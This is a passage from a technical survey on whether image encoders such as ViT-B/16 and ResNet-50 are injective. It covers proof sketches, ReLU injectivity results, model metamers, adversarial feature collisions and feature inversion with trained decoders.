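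1. **Smoothness.** They show that the model's final vector r is a real-analytic function of its weights θ, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials, softmax, GELU and LayerNorm (with its small constant) are all real-analytic, as is any chain of them.
2. **All or almost nothing.** For two different prompts s and t, they define h(θ) as the squared distance between r(s) and r(t). A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume.
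3. **One separating example.** To rule out the first possibility, they need a single choice of weights for which r(s) and r(t) differ. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token (the unit of text the model reads), they set the transformer blocks to zero, so that the residual connections pass the last token through unchanged, and choose suitable token and position vectors. If the prompts first differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies a signal from it.
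4. **Finitely many pairs.** The collision sets of all pairs together still have zero volume, so weights drawn from any distribution with a density almost surely avoid them.
5. **Training.** A step of gradient descent turns θ into θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss. The danger is that this map might squash a region of weights onto the collision set. It could do so only if the determinant of its derivative were zero throughout a region, and the determinant is real-analytic too, so one non-zero value is enough to exclude this.

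For step 5, Nikolaou and colleagues compute the determinant with all weights at zero. Let w be the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the target probabilities, and let k be the width of the final vector. The second derivatives of the loss then have the eigenvalues |w|, −|w| and 0, which gives a determinant of

(1 − η²|w|²)ᵏ

The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. So the weights still have a density after any finite number of steps, and step 4 applies again. The result also holds for gradient descent on arbitrary batches of examples.

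Two related papers prove parts of this under other conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, in a randomly initialised transformer, the map from inputs to each layer is almost surely injective on countable sets of inputs, but the theorem does not cover training. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) considers one layer of a language model at a time and shows that if at least one choice of weights makes the layer injective on a finite set of prompts, then all choices outside a set of zero volume do.

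### Adapting the proof to a vision transformer

Nikolaou and colleagues call the extension of their theorem to vision transformers an open problem, and no published proof appears to have solved it since. *QuoVLA* (2026) applies the theorem to a model that combines vision, language and robot actions, but its argument concerns the model's decoder and requires the map that supplies the decoder's inputs to be injective. The adaptation below is a sketch, not an established theorem.

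Steps 1, 2 and 4 apply unchanged to a vision transformer with GELU activations whose input set is all 8-bit images of one size, because the patch embedding is linear and this set is finite.

Step 3 needs new separating weights. Two different images differ in at least one pixel value, say in patch i. We can choose a patch embedding that writes only that pixel value into the token, and give patch i a distinctive position code. One attention head can then make the CLS token attend almost entirely to patch i and copy the pixel value. All other blocks can be zero. LayerNorm rescales the copied value, but a larger value still gives a larger result, so the two CLS tokens differ. If the classifier averages its patch tokens instead, they can all copy the value from patch i into an otherwise unused direction. The embedding weights should then be small, so that LayerNorm's rescaling cannot cancel the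 difference.

The proof depends on the position codes. Without them, two images made of the same patches in a different order have the same CLS token for every choice of weights, so h is zero everywhere and step 3 fails.

For plain gradient descent, step 5 also survives. A classifier's head usually adds a constant for each class, which multiplies the determinant at zero by (1 − η/c)ᶜ⁻¹ for c classes. This factor is positive as well. Altered training images and softened labels cause no difficulty, because the argument allows any batch and any target probabilities. The usual training recipe differs in two other ways, however:

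- **The optimiser.** Engineers usually train vision transformers with Adam, which divides a running average of past gradients by a measure of their typical size. Both averages start at zero, so a step depends on more than the current weights. One would have to show that the whole run, as a map from initial to final weights, does not squash a region, and a single-step determinant does not show this.
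- **The starting point.** Many programs start the biases at exactly 0 and the LayerNorm scales at exactly 1. These weights do not have a density over the full parameter space, as the theorem requires. Adding a tiny random number to every starting value would fix this. The problem also affects language models trained in this way.

The sketch therefore supports the claim that the encoder is almost surely injective on 8-bit images at a fully random initialisation and after plain gradient descent, but not yet after the usual training. If two images have different final vectors, they also differ in their patch tokens at every layer from which the network computes that vector.

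A proof that two images have different features does not show how far apart those features are. The final LayerNorm confines the feature vectors to a ball in 767 dimensions, with a radius of at most √768 if the learned scales do not exceed 1. There are 2^1,204,224 possible 8-bit images of 224 × 224 pixels. If they all have different features, at least two of the feature vectors must be less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ apart, which is far below the smallest positive number in float32, a standard 32-bit number format (about 10⁻⁴⁵).

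The theorem also does not strictly cover any network stored on a computer, because all the weight settings a computer can store form a finite set, which has zero volume. Evidence about stored networks therefore has to come from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. The closest two vectors in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.620 apart. These results are reassuring for ordinary text, but the prompts are a tiny sample of all possible inputs.

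### Why ReLU networks escape the argument

ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not zero everywhere. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails, and two different images can have the same features for a set of weights with positive volume.

The smallest example is a single unit with two pixel values, w₁x + w₂y. Without the ReLU, the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 0) give the same output only if w₁ = w₂, which is a line in the plane of weights and has no area. With the ReLU, they also give the same output whenever both sums are negative, because both outputs are then 0. If w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, this happens about 32% of the time. With ten such units, all of them must output 0 for both inputs, which has a probability of about 1 in 79,000. Adding more units makes a collision between two given inputs very unlikely, but the probability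 never reaches zero.

A full network can give every image the same features. This happens in ResNet-50 if every constant in the first layer is negative enough to turn off every unit in that layer for every image in the cube. It still happens after small changes to the weights, so the weight settings that cause it fill a region with positive volume. The residual connections cannot prevent it, because they start after the first layer, where the differences between images are already lost. A trained network is unlikely to be in this region, since it could not classify anything, but the region's existence rules out a theorem for "almost all weights" like the one for GELU.

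The training step of the proof may extend to ReLU. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) studies when gradient descent avoids mapping a set of weights with positive volume to one with zero volume, for piecewise analytic activations, which include ReLU. Even then, the theorem would not hold for ReLU, because the collision set already has positive volume before training starts.

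### When a single ReLU layer is injective

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact condition for a single layer ReLU(Wx) to be injective, where W is a matrix and x can be any list of n real numbers. A row w of W is active at x if w·x is zero or more. The layer is injective if and only if, at every x, the active rows span the n-dimensional input space.

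Both directions have short proofs. Suppose the active rows at some x do not span the space. Then some direction is at right angles to all of them. A small enough step from x in that direction leaves their outputs unchanged, and the inactive rows still give 0, so two different inputs have the same output. Conversely, suppose the active rows span the space at every point, and x and y have the same output. Any row that is active at the midpoint of x and y must have the same product with both, so x − y is at right angles to that row. These rows span the space, so x − y is zero.

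The condition requires the width m to be at least 2n. For any x at which no row gives exactly zero, at least n rows must be active at x and at least n at −x, and no row can be active at both. Puthawala and colleagues show that a width of 2n can be enough, because the layer that outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) has 2n outputs, and subtracting the second block from the first gives back x.

They also give a rule for layers that add a constant to each row before the ReLU. It states that such a layer is injective exactly when it is still injective after deleting the rows with negative constants and setting the other constants to zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x) together determine any real number x, but these changes leave only ReLU(−x), which is 0 for every positive x.

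Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, include the constants and restrict the inputs to a chosen set, which is closer to an image encoder's situation. A row now counts as active if its sum, including the constant, is zero or more. If the active rows span the space at every point of a convex set, the layer is injective on that set. They prove the converse for sets that are open or strictly convex (having no flat faces). The converse also holds for the pixel cube, although it is neither. If the layer is injective on the cube, it is injective on the cube's interior, which is open, so the active rows span the space at every interior point. They also span it on the faces, because a sum that is zero or more at interior points approaching a face is still zero or more on the face.

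On the cube, a ReLU layer can be injective with n outputs instead of 2n. For example, applying ReLU to each pixel value separately leaves every image unchanged, because pixel values are never negative. The bound of 2n does not apply here because it came from comparing x with −x, and the cube does not contain the negative of any image except the black one.

### Random layers and deep networks

A random layer needs many more than 2n rows to be injective on all real inputs, where n is the input dimension. With independent Gaussian weights, each row is active at a given x with probability 1/2, so 2n rows provide about n active ones at a typical x, but injectivity requires n active rows at every x. As Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) explain in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, slightly fewer than 2n random rows will almost certainly all be inactive at some x, so the layer needs about another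 n rows, for a total of at least 3n.

Several more papers narrowed down the ratio m/n at which the layer becomes injective. Puthawala and colleagues showed that, as n grows, the probability of injectivity goes to 0 for ratios up to 3.3 and to 1 for ratios of 10.5 or more. Paleka and Clum lowered the upper figure to 9.091, and a geometric calculation suggested a sharp threshold at about 8.34. Maillard and colleagues ruled out 8.34 by proving injectivity from a ratio of about 7.65, and used methods from statistical physics to predict a threshold near 6.698. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, preprint, October 2026) proves that a sharp threshold exists and lies between 4 and 7. The value 6.698 still comes from numerical calculation. At that ratio, a typical input activates about 3.35 rows per input dimension, while the worst input activates only one per dimension.

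The first convolution of ResNet-50 has 5.33 outputs for every pixel value, which is below the threshold for random weights. It could still be injective, because it repeats the same 64 filters across the image, so its weights are not independent, and its inputs come from the cube. The exact condition would determine whether the layer is injective for a given set of filters, but checking the active rows at every image takes a lot of computation, because the number of patterns of active and inactive rows can grow exponentially.

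If every layer of a deep network is injective, so is the network. The converse is false, because a ReLU is not injective on all real inputs, but applying a second ReLU to the output of an injective ReLU layer changes nothing, so the network remains injective. Puthawala and colleagues also show that a deep network can be injective if the dimension doubles only once between the input and the final output. They can approximate a network that maps k numbers to 2k + 1 numbers by an injective one.

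An image classifier has fewer outputs than inputs, so these results don't help on the full cube. They may help for natural images, if those form a much smaller set. If 1,023 numbers were enough to generate every photograph, then by the last result, 2,047 outputs would be enough for an injective network to exist close to any given one. ResNet-50 has 2,048. But nobody knows whether photographs can be described so compactly, and a trained network isn't necessarily injective just because one close to it is.

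### Counting what a computer can store

A 224 × 224 colour image with 8 bits per value takes 150,528 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2^1,204,224 such images. ResNet-50's 2,048 features in float32 take 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 different feature vectors. By the pigeonhole principle, some images must share a vector. On average, at least 2^1,138,688 images map to each vector that occurs.

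This result holds for any weights and any activation function. Because computers round, it applies even to networks that are almost surely injective in exact arithmetic. But it guarantees collisions only from a later point in the network than the Borsuk-Ulam argument does. A layer needs only 1,204,224 / 32 = 37,632 float32 numbers to have a distinct state for every 8-bit image. The last group of blocks in ResNet-50 outputs 100,352 numbers, which is few enough to force collisions in the cube but not among 8-bit images. Collisions among 8-bit images become unavoidable only at the average pooling.

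The pigeonhole count does not show whether any two existing photographs have the same features. Suppose 2⁵⁰ photographs exist, about a million billion. They would form about 2⁹⁹ pairs. If their feature vectors behaved like random draws from 2¹²⁰ equally likely values, the chance of even one collision would be below one in a million. That many values requires only 120 bits, less than 0.2% of the 65,536 available. Real features are not random draws, and two nearly identical photographs are more likely to collide than two unrelated ones. Still, nearly all the images in the pigeonhole count look like noise, and the unavoidable collisions could all be among them. Experimenters can search for collisions by optimisation, but the count does not help them decide where to look.

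The table applies to networks with arbitrary trained weights unless otherwise noted. "Not settled" means the question can't be answered with these arguments. The almost-sure results also apply to photographs, but the "not injective" entries do not.

| Layer | Pixel cube, exact arithmetic | 8-bit images, exact arithmetic | 8-bit images, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before the last group of blocks | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
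| ResNet-50, after the last group of blocks | Not injective | Not settled | Not settled |
| ResNet-50, feature vector | Not injective | Not settled | Not injective |
| ViT-B/16, patch tokens before the final LayerNorm | Not settled | Almost surely injective at random initialisation (sketch) | Not settled |
| ViT-B/16, patch tokens after the final LayerNorm | Not injective | Almost surely injective at random initialisation (sketch) | Not settled |
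| ViT-B/16, CLS token or average | Not injective | Almost surely injective at random initialisation (sketch) | Not injective |

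## Different images found to have nearly the same features

The Borsuk-Ulam argument proves that some pair of different images has identical ResNet-50 features, but it gives no practical way to find such a pair. Experimenters can search for one by using the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels to adjust an image until its features are close to those of a target image. These searches find pairs with only nearly identical features. Some of the adjusted images look like television static, and others look like ordinary photographs of something different from what the target shows.

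### How to make a metamer

A metamer is an image synthesised to match another image's activations at a chosen layer while free to differ in pixels. The word comes from research on human perception, where it means physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for image and audio networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, then tested many more networks, using this procedure:

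1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations A at the chosen layer.
2. Start a new image as random noise around mid-grey, with a mean pixel value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05.
3. Compute the new image's activations A′ and the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, leaving the network's weights alone.
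5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 24,000 updates, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000.

The result counts as a metamer only if it passes two tests. Three measures of agreement between A and A′ (two correlation coefficients and a signal-to-noise ratio) must each fall outside the distribution for a million random pairs of training images. The network must also assign the result and the photograph to the same category, out of 16.

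Activations at later layers then match too, but those at earlier layers can differ. The method works for any network built from differentiable operations. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that process graphs instead of images.

### Whether people recognise metamers

A metamer and its original photograph have nearly the same features in a network. If those features left out only information that people also don't use to name an object, people should recognise the metamer. Feather and colleagues tested this with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, car and keyboard. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were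 right about 89% of the time on ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

The experiments covered five networks trained on ImageNet and five pretrained on larger datasets. In all ten, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper. Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original photograph, while recognition at the latest stages was close to chance. The networks still classified their own metamers as reliably as the photographs. Differences in how well the activations matched did not predict which metamers people recognised, so a poor match does not explain the result.

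The deepest stage in these experiments, labelled "final", comes after the linear head. A metamer from this stage matches the photograph's logits, so its feature vector may differ from the photograph's by a vector in the head's null space. Only the earlier stages provide evidence about the encoder alone, but Feather and colleagues found that metamers from late stages in general were poorly recognized.

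Four self-supervised networks gave similar results, as did two networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape. Adversarial training helped more. It trains the network on correctly labelled images with small pixel changes computed to push it towards a wrong label. Metamers from these networks were significantly more recognisable in every case, while training with random pixel changes of the same size had no such benefit. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The scores also overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because people chose from 16 categories and can often pick the right one for a badly distorted picture.

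It's not clear why adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial changes had no significant correlation with the recognisability of final-stage metamers (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099), though 25 is too few to rule out a modest relationship. Two variants of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, provide clearer evidence that resistance isn't the only factor. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were about equally resistant to adversarial changes, but the variant with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers.

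Other networks also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50. Across networks and layers, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks also recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances (changes that leave its activations the same) in addition to those the task requires.

### Metamers for several networks at once

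If the strange metamers come from the peculiarities of one network, an image that matches a photograph's features in several networks should look more like the photograph. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by adjusting one image to match a photograph in several networks, taking ten steps on each network before switching to the next. They matched features at layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network.

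Recognisability here means that classifiers assign the metamer and the photograph to the same class, so the scores are not directly comparable with the human results. Every set of networks gave recognisable metamers at the early layers. At 80% depth, single networks no longer did, but a set of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) gave natural-looking, recognisable images, as did a set of adversarially trained convolutional networks. Four ordinary vision transformers gave images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable. Four adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that scored low on recognisability.

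An image that matches a photograph in four networks must lie in the intersection of four preimage sets. Requiring a match in all four rules out many noise-like solutions, but each network on its own still has them. The four networks together are also far from injective on the pixel cube. The final feature vectors of the four convolutional networks contain 7,680 numbers in total, compared with 150,528 pixel values, so the proof of exact collisions also applies to the combined vector.

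### Giving one photograph the features of another

A search can also start from one photograph and aim for the features of an unrelated one. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) change a source image to bring its features as close as possible to those of a guide image, while changing each pixel value by at most δ. With δ = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, they report negligible visible distortion and no trace of the guide. In one example, a picture of a car has almost the same activations as a photograph of a dog.

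Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early convolutional network with 154,587 input values. Its FC7 layer feeds the last linear layer, so it holds the feature vector. Sabour and colleagues measured distances in the activations of the targeted layer, then divided the altered image's distance from the guide by the source image's distance from the guide. This ratio is 1 if the search made no progress and would be 0 for an exact collision. The table gives mean ratios.

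| Layer | Numbers held | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | Trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | Trained | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | Trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | Random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | Random, orthogonal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At FC7, changing each pixel value by at most 10 removes on average 88% of the distance to the guide. The altered image was often closer to the guide than any unaltered photograph of the guide's class was. In a test with 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never the source's label. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of training images. For five other networks, this figure was between 72% and 91%.

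Near-collisions of this kind also occur with random weights, so they don't require training. The number of dimensions doesn't explain how close the search gets. Norm2 has few enough dimensions for the Borsuk-Ulam theorem to guarantee collisions in the cube, and Conv2 has too many, but the ratios for the two trained layers are almost the same. The theorem guarantees only that some pair of images collides, whereas the search needs an image close to a particular source whose features match those of a particular guide.

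The matches are also specific to one network. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes were large enough to see. It also often failed at FC7 in a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method that accepts any target vector, including one that does not come from an image. Feather and colleagues later tested their two AlexNet variants on Sabour and colleagues' altered images. Both variants were more robust to these images than the standard AlexNet, although one variant's metamers were much more recognisable than the other's. The two kinds of search therefore measure different properties of an encoder, even though both look for approximate collisions.

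### How far sets of equivalent images extend

A single metamer is one image from a very large set. Two methods explore such sets more widely, but both hold fixed much less than the whole feature vector.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that changes an image as much as possible while keeping a single unit's activation roughly constant. It starts with a reference image that strongly activates the unit. A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the lists both to move the picture's activations at an earlier layer far from those of the reference and to keep the unit's response the same. The method needs no gradients, so researchers could also use it on neurons in a living brain.

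The units were mostly the class outputs of ResNet-50. When the method maximised the change in the pixels, the images differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. Maximising the change at a middle layer mainly altered texture, and at a late layer it mainly altered pose. As the method targeted deeper layers, the images became easier for people and other networks to classify if they came from a standard network, but harder if they came from an adversarially trained one. The advantage that Feather and colleagues found for adversarial training may therefore depend on which part of the set a search explores.

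"Invariant" is a loose term in these experiments. Across 77 output units of the adversarially trained network, responses to the new images were on average 34% lower than responses to the reference. Even if two images matched exactly on one logit, that would fix only one direction in ResNet-50's feature space, and their features could still differ along the other 2,047.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) holds the network's confidence in one class fixed while moving from a source image towards a target image of another class. Let v be the direction from the current image to the target and g the gradient of the confidence. The method, level-set traversal, moves along

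v − (v·g / ‖g‖²) g

This is the part of v perpendicular to g, so a small step along it leaves the confidence unchanged to first order. The walk can reach images that people would assign to a different class, while the network stays confident in the source's class. The paper also reports that confidence stays high along the straight line from the source to the end of the walk. It describes the high-confidence region as star-like, with the source at the centre and straight arms extending towards images of arbitrary classes.

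The preimage set of a feature vector is only part of such a region, and it may not be star-like, or even connected. The walk could be adapted to test this by removing the gradients of all 2,048 ResNet-50 features from v, instead of just one gradient, which would still leave at least 148,480 dimensions to move in. This count doesn't show whether the walk would reach an unrelated image or get stuck on the way.

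### From an approximate match to an exact one

Feather and colleagues state that their metamers' activations never exactly match those of the original images. The correlation between the two is typically close to 1, but even two vectors with a correlation of 0.99 differ by 14% of their length once they are centered to zero mean and scaled to equal length. A metamer can also match its original better than any of a million random pairs of photographs match each other and still not be close in absolute terms, because random photographs usually have very different activations.

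Under some conditions, an exact collision must lie near an approximate one. Let r be the remaining difference between the target features and those of the image found, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A small pixel change Δ alters the features by about JΔ. If the rows of J are linearly independent, some Δ satisfies JΔ = r, and the shortest one has a length of at most

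‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / s

where s is the smallest singular value of J. If the corrected image stays inside the pixel cube and inside the small region where ResNet-50 is linear plus a constant, it has exactly the target features in exact arithmetic. Correlations and distance ratios measure only the size of r, so they cannot show whether this works. When s is very small, the required correction may be too large.

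The argument applies only to the pixel cube, because the corrected pixel values will generally not be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding them changes the features again. Metamers of vision transformers have only approximately the same features, so they do not contradict the sketched proof of injectivity on 8-bit images.

Nearly identical features are often enough to make a classifier treat two different images alike. If two feature vectors differ by r, their logits differ by at most σ₁‖r‖, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the classifier's head. But the encoder may still preserve the difference between the images, since a later program could amplify r.

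### How the search affects what it finds

The searches produce very different images partly because they start from different images. With a linear encoder f(x) = Ax, every gradient step is a weighted sum of the rows of A, so the part of the starting image at right angles to those rows never changes. If the search succeeds, it ends at whichever image with the target features is closest to the starting noise. With 2,048 features and 150,528 pixel values, at least 98.6% of the noise's variance remains on average. This figure does not apply to a real encoder, which isn't linear, but much of the noise in a late-stage metamer may be left over from the starting image because matching the target features did not require removing it.

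Not every encoder has unrecognisable metamers. If the features were the 2,028 pixel values of a 26 × 26 colour thumbnail, the same search would produce a blurry version of the photograph with some noise on top, and people could probably still recognise many of the objects. The near-chance results are therefore evidence about which information the networks' late layers keep. The improvement from adversarial training supports this, because those searches also started from noise.

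Feather and colleagues tried other optimisation settings, which changed how the metamers looked but did not make them easy to recognise. In AlexNet, adding a preference for smooth images made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample evenly from all the matching images, which could distort comparisons between networks. Uneven sampling cannot undermine the basic finding, because one unrecognisable image with matching activations is enough to show that a network is insensitive to something people need for recognition. A claim about what most matching images look like would require a representative sample.

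A good result on the metamer test is also weaker evidence than a bad one, because an encoder that passed on every pixel value unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers without having learned anything about objects. Feather and colleagues suggest that biological vision might represent pose and similar details separately from the object's identity instead of discarding them. An injective encoder could do this too, with a linear head that uses only the directions for identity.

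### Whether collisions with unnatural images matter

Most late-stage metamers from standard networks do not look like anything a camera would record, so they are evidence about the set of all possible pixel arrays but only weak evidence about whether two real photographs could have the same features. The altered images of Sabour and colleagues are harder to judge, because they look like ordinary photographs to people, but an optimiser adjusted their pixel values by up to a few units. Unaltered photographs in the same experiments were usually much further apart in feature space, even within one class.

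The reply is that an encoder must be judged on the inputs it can receive. A public image search or content filter accepts any valid file, so testing it on natural images alone is not enough. Someone trying to fool it needs only one suitable near-collision, however rare these are among photographs. This argument is much weaker for a factory-line camera that nobody can tamper with, since a collision with static may never occur there.

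Whether a certain feature vector can be interpreted as "dog" depends on which images are considered. The interpretation may be reliable for unaltered photographs, because only dogs produce vectors close to it. But it is false for the set of all images that a person would call photographs, including altered ones, because a picture of a car can produce nearly the same vector.

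## How much of an image can be rebuilt from its features

Feature inversion means rebuilding a photograph from its features. A metamer can be any image with matching features, but the only correct result of feature inversion is the original photograph. The features may not determine that photograph, so most methods also use general knowledge of what photographs look like. The results look more natural than metamers but are harder to interpret, because part of each rebuilt picture may come from that knowledge rather than the features.

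### Searching for the image or training a decoder

One method is the search that produces metamers, with a preference for natural-looking images added. To invert a feature vector z, a program adjusts an image x to reduce

‖f(x) − z‖ + λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, for example for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ is its weight.

The other method is to train a second network, the decoder, to turn features into an image. Engineers freeze the encoder, compute the features of many photographs, and adjust the decoder until its outputs resemble the photographs. Training takes a long time, but the finished decoder rebuilds an image in a single pass and does not need the encoder's gradients.

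### What the best decoder returns

Suppose several images share the feature vector z. Let m be their average, weighted by how often each one occurs in the data. If the decoder returns the image a for z, its expected squared error over these images is

E‖x − a‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − a‖²

The cross term is zero because the deviations x − m average to zero. The decoder affects only the last term, so the best choice is a = m. The remaining error, E‖x − m‖², is the average squared distance of the images from their mean. Averaged over all feature vectors, it is the lowest squared error any decoder can reach.

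Decoders trained on squared error produce blurry images because averaging the images that share the same features gives the lowest expected error. For example, suppose an encoder outputs the larger of two pixel values, as max pooling does, and the data contain only the images (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. Both images have the feature 1. A decoder that always returns (1, 0) is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A decoder that always returns the grey image (0.5, 0.5) has a squared error of 0.5 every time. Training therefore favours the second decoder, although the grey image never occurs in the data.

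If the loss is instead the sum of absolute differences, every possible answer in this example, including the grey image and the two real ones, has an average error of 1. Many decoders also have an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones, and the decoder's loss rises when the discriminator succeeds. This pushes the decoder towards (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are both sharp, but the one it produces will be completely wrong half the time.

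Reconstruction error also depends on how often each colliding image occurs. If (1, 0) makes up 99% of the data, the best squared-error decoder returns (0.99, 0.01), and its average error is only 0.0198. A collision with a rare image barely affects the average, and a collision with a noise-like metamer that never occurs in the data does not affect it at all. Reconstruction error is therefore evidence about collisions among images like those in the test set, but almost no evidence about collisions in the rest of the pixel cube.

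For those images, a low error shows that the average spread is small, because no decoder can have a squared error below that spread, whatever loss it was trained with. If two images have the same features, the decoder returns the same picture for both, so if that picture is within a distance e of each, the two images are at most 2e apart. The test images must be new to the decoder, because a decoder that had memorised its training pairs would reconstruct those images perfectly for any encoder that gave them distinct features.

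A high error is harder to interpret. A single random weighted sum of the pixels almost surely gives every 8-bit image a different value, so in exact arithmetic the spread is zero and a perfect decoder exists. But that decoder would have to recover about 1.2 million bits from the digits of one number, so nobody could expect to train it.

### Images rebuilt from a classifier's logits

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the search method to convolutional networks in 2015. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders for the same purpose in 2016. Their first decoders minimised pixel errors and produced blurry images. Dosovitskiy and Brox then added an adversarial loss and a perceptual loss, which compares two images by their activations in another network. The new decoders recovered colours, textures and a rough arrangement from logits. But Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Understanding Invariance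 via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) that a person could identify the object in only about half of the eleven examples Dosovitskiy and Brox had published.

Teterwak and colleagues suspected that the decoder was at fault, so they trained a stronger one. It receives the logits of a 64 × 64 image plus 120 random numbers, and a discriminator scores its output on whether it looks real and whether it fits the logits. They used it on three ImageNet classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and Inception-V3.

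The rebuilt images mostly had the right colours, textures and kind of background, and often a recognisable object. They did not reliably preserve left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects, such as hockey players in a scene. To the eye, misclassified images were rebuilt about as faithfully as correctly classified ones.

Adversarial training made the rebuilt images closer to the originals. Four people each compared rebuilt versions of 64 images with the originals, and they chose the version from the adversarially trained ResNet as the closer one 76.5% of the time. LPIPS, a perceptual distance for which lower is better, was 0.3138 for this network and 0.3755 for the standard one. Earlier work with the search method had found a similar advantage, which could mean that the adversarially trained network keeps more information or only that its gradients guide the search better.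 The result of Teterwak and colleagues favours the first explanation, because a trained decoder does not use the encoder's gradients. However, the network might instead store the same information in a form that is easier to decode.

Some of the recovered detail has no effect on the class probabilities. For the adversarially trained network, adding the same constant to every logit changed the contrast and sharpness of the rebuilt image, even though the softmax cancels such a shift. Brightening a photograph also shifted that network's logits in a consistent direction.

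These results also apply to the feature vector. The head computes the logits from the features, so the features contain everything a decoder can recover from the logits, and possibly more. However, the images were small. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values, or about 12 for each of the 1,000 logits, while a full-size image has more than 70 for each of ResNet-50's features.

### Rebuilding images from patch tokens

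The patch tokens of a vision transformer hold far more numbers than its final vector, and decoders trained on them reconstruct the image much more closely. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze three pretrained encoders and trained a large transformer decoder for each. They wanted to improve image generators, which often work on a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels. The decoder's loss combines absolute pixel differences, LPIPS and an adversarial term.

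The table compares the results with SD-VAE, the autoencoder used by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The last column gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each encoder's features.

| Encoder | What it was trained to do | rFID (lower is better) | Linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | Fill in hidden parts of images | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | Match a teacher network's output for altered views of an image | 0.49 | 84.5% |
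| SigLIP2-B | Match images with text, plus image tasks | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | Compress and rebuild images | 0.62 | 8.0% |

The score rFID compares the original images with the rebuilt ones as two collections. A fixed network computes features for every image, and rFID measures the distance between the two collections using the mean and covariance of their features. Because it never compares a rebuilt image with its own original, a decoder that returned the original photographs but matched every one to the wrong input would still get a perfect score of 0.

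The comparison with SD-VAE is also less surprising given the size of each encoder's output. SD-VAE compresses a 256 × 256 image to 4,096 numbers, while each of the other three encoders in the table outputs 256 tokens of 768 numbers, or 196,608 in total, which is as many as the image has pixel values. These three encoders didn't have to compress the image, but it was an open question whether training had made them discard detail anyway.

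Scores for individual images give a better answer. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error MSE, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE)

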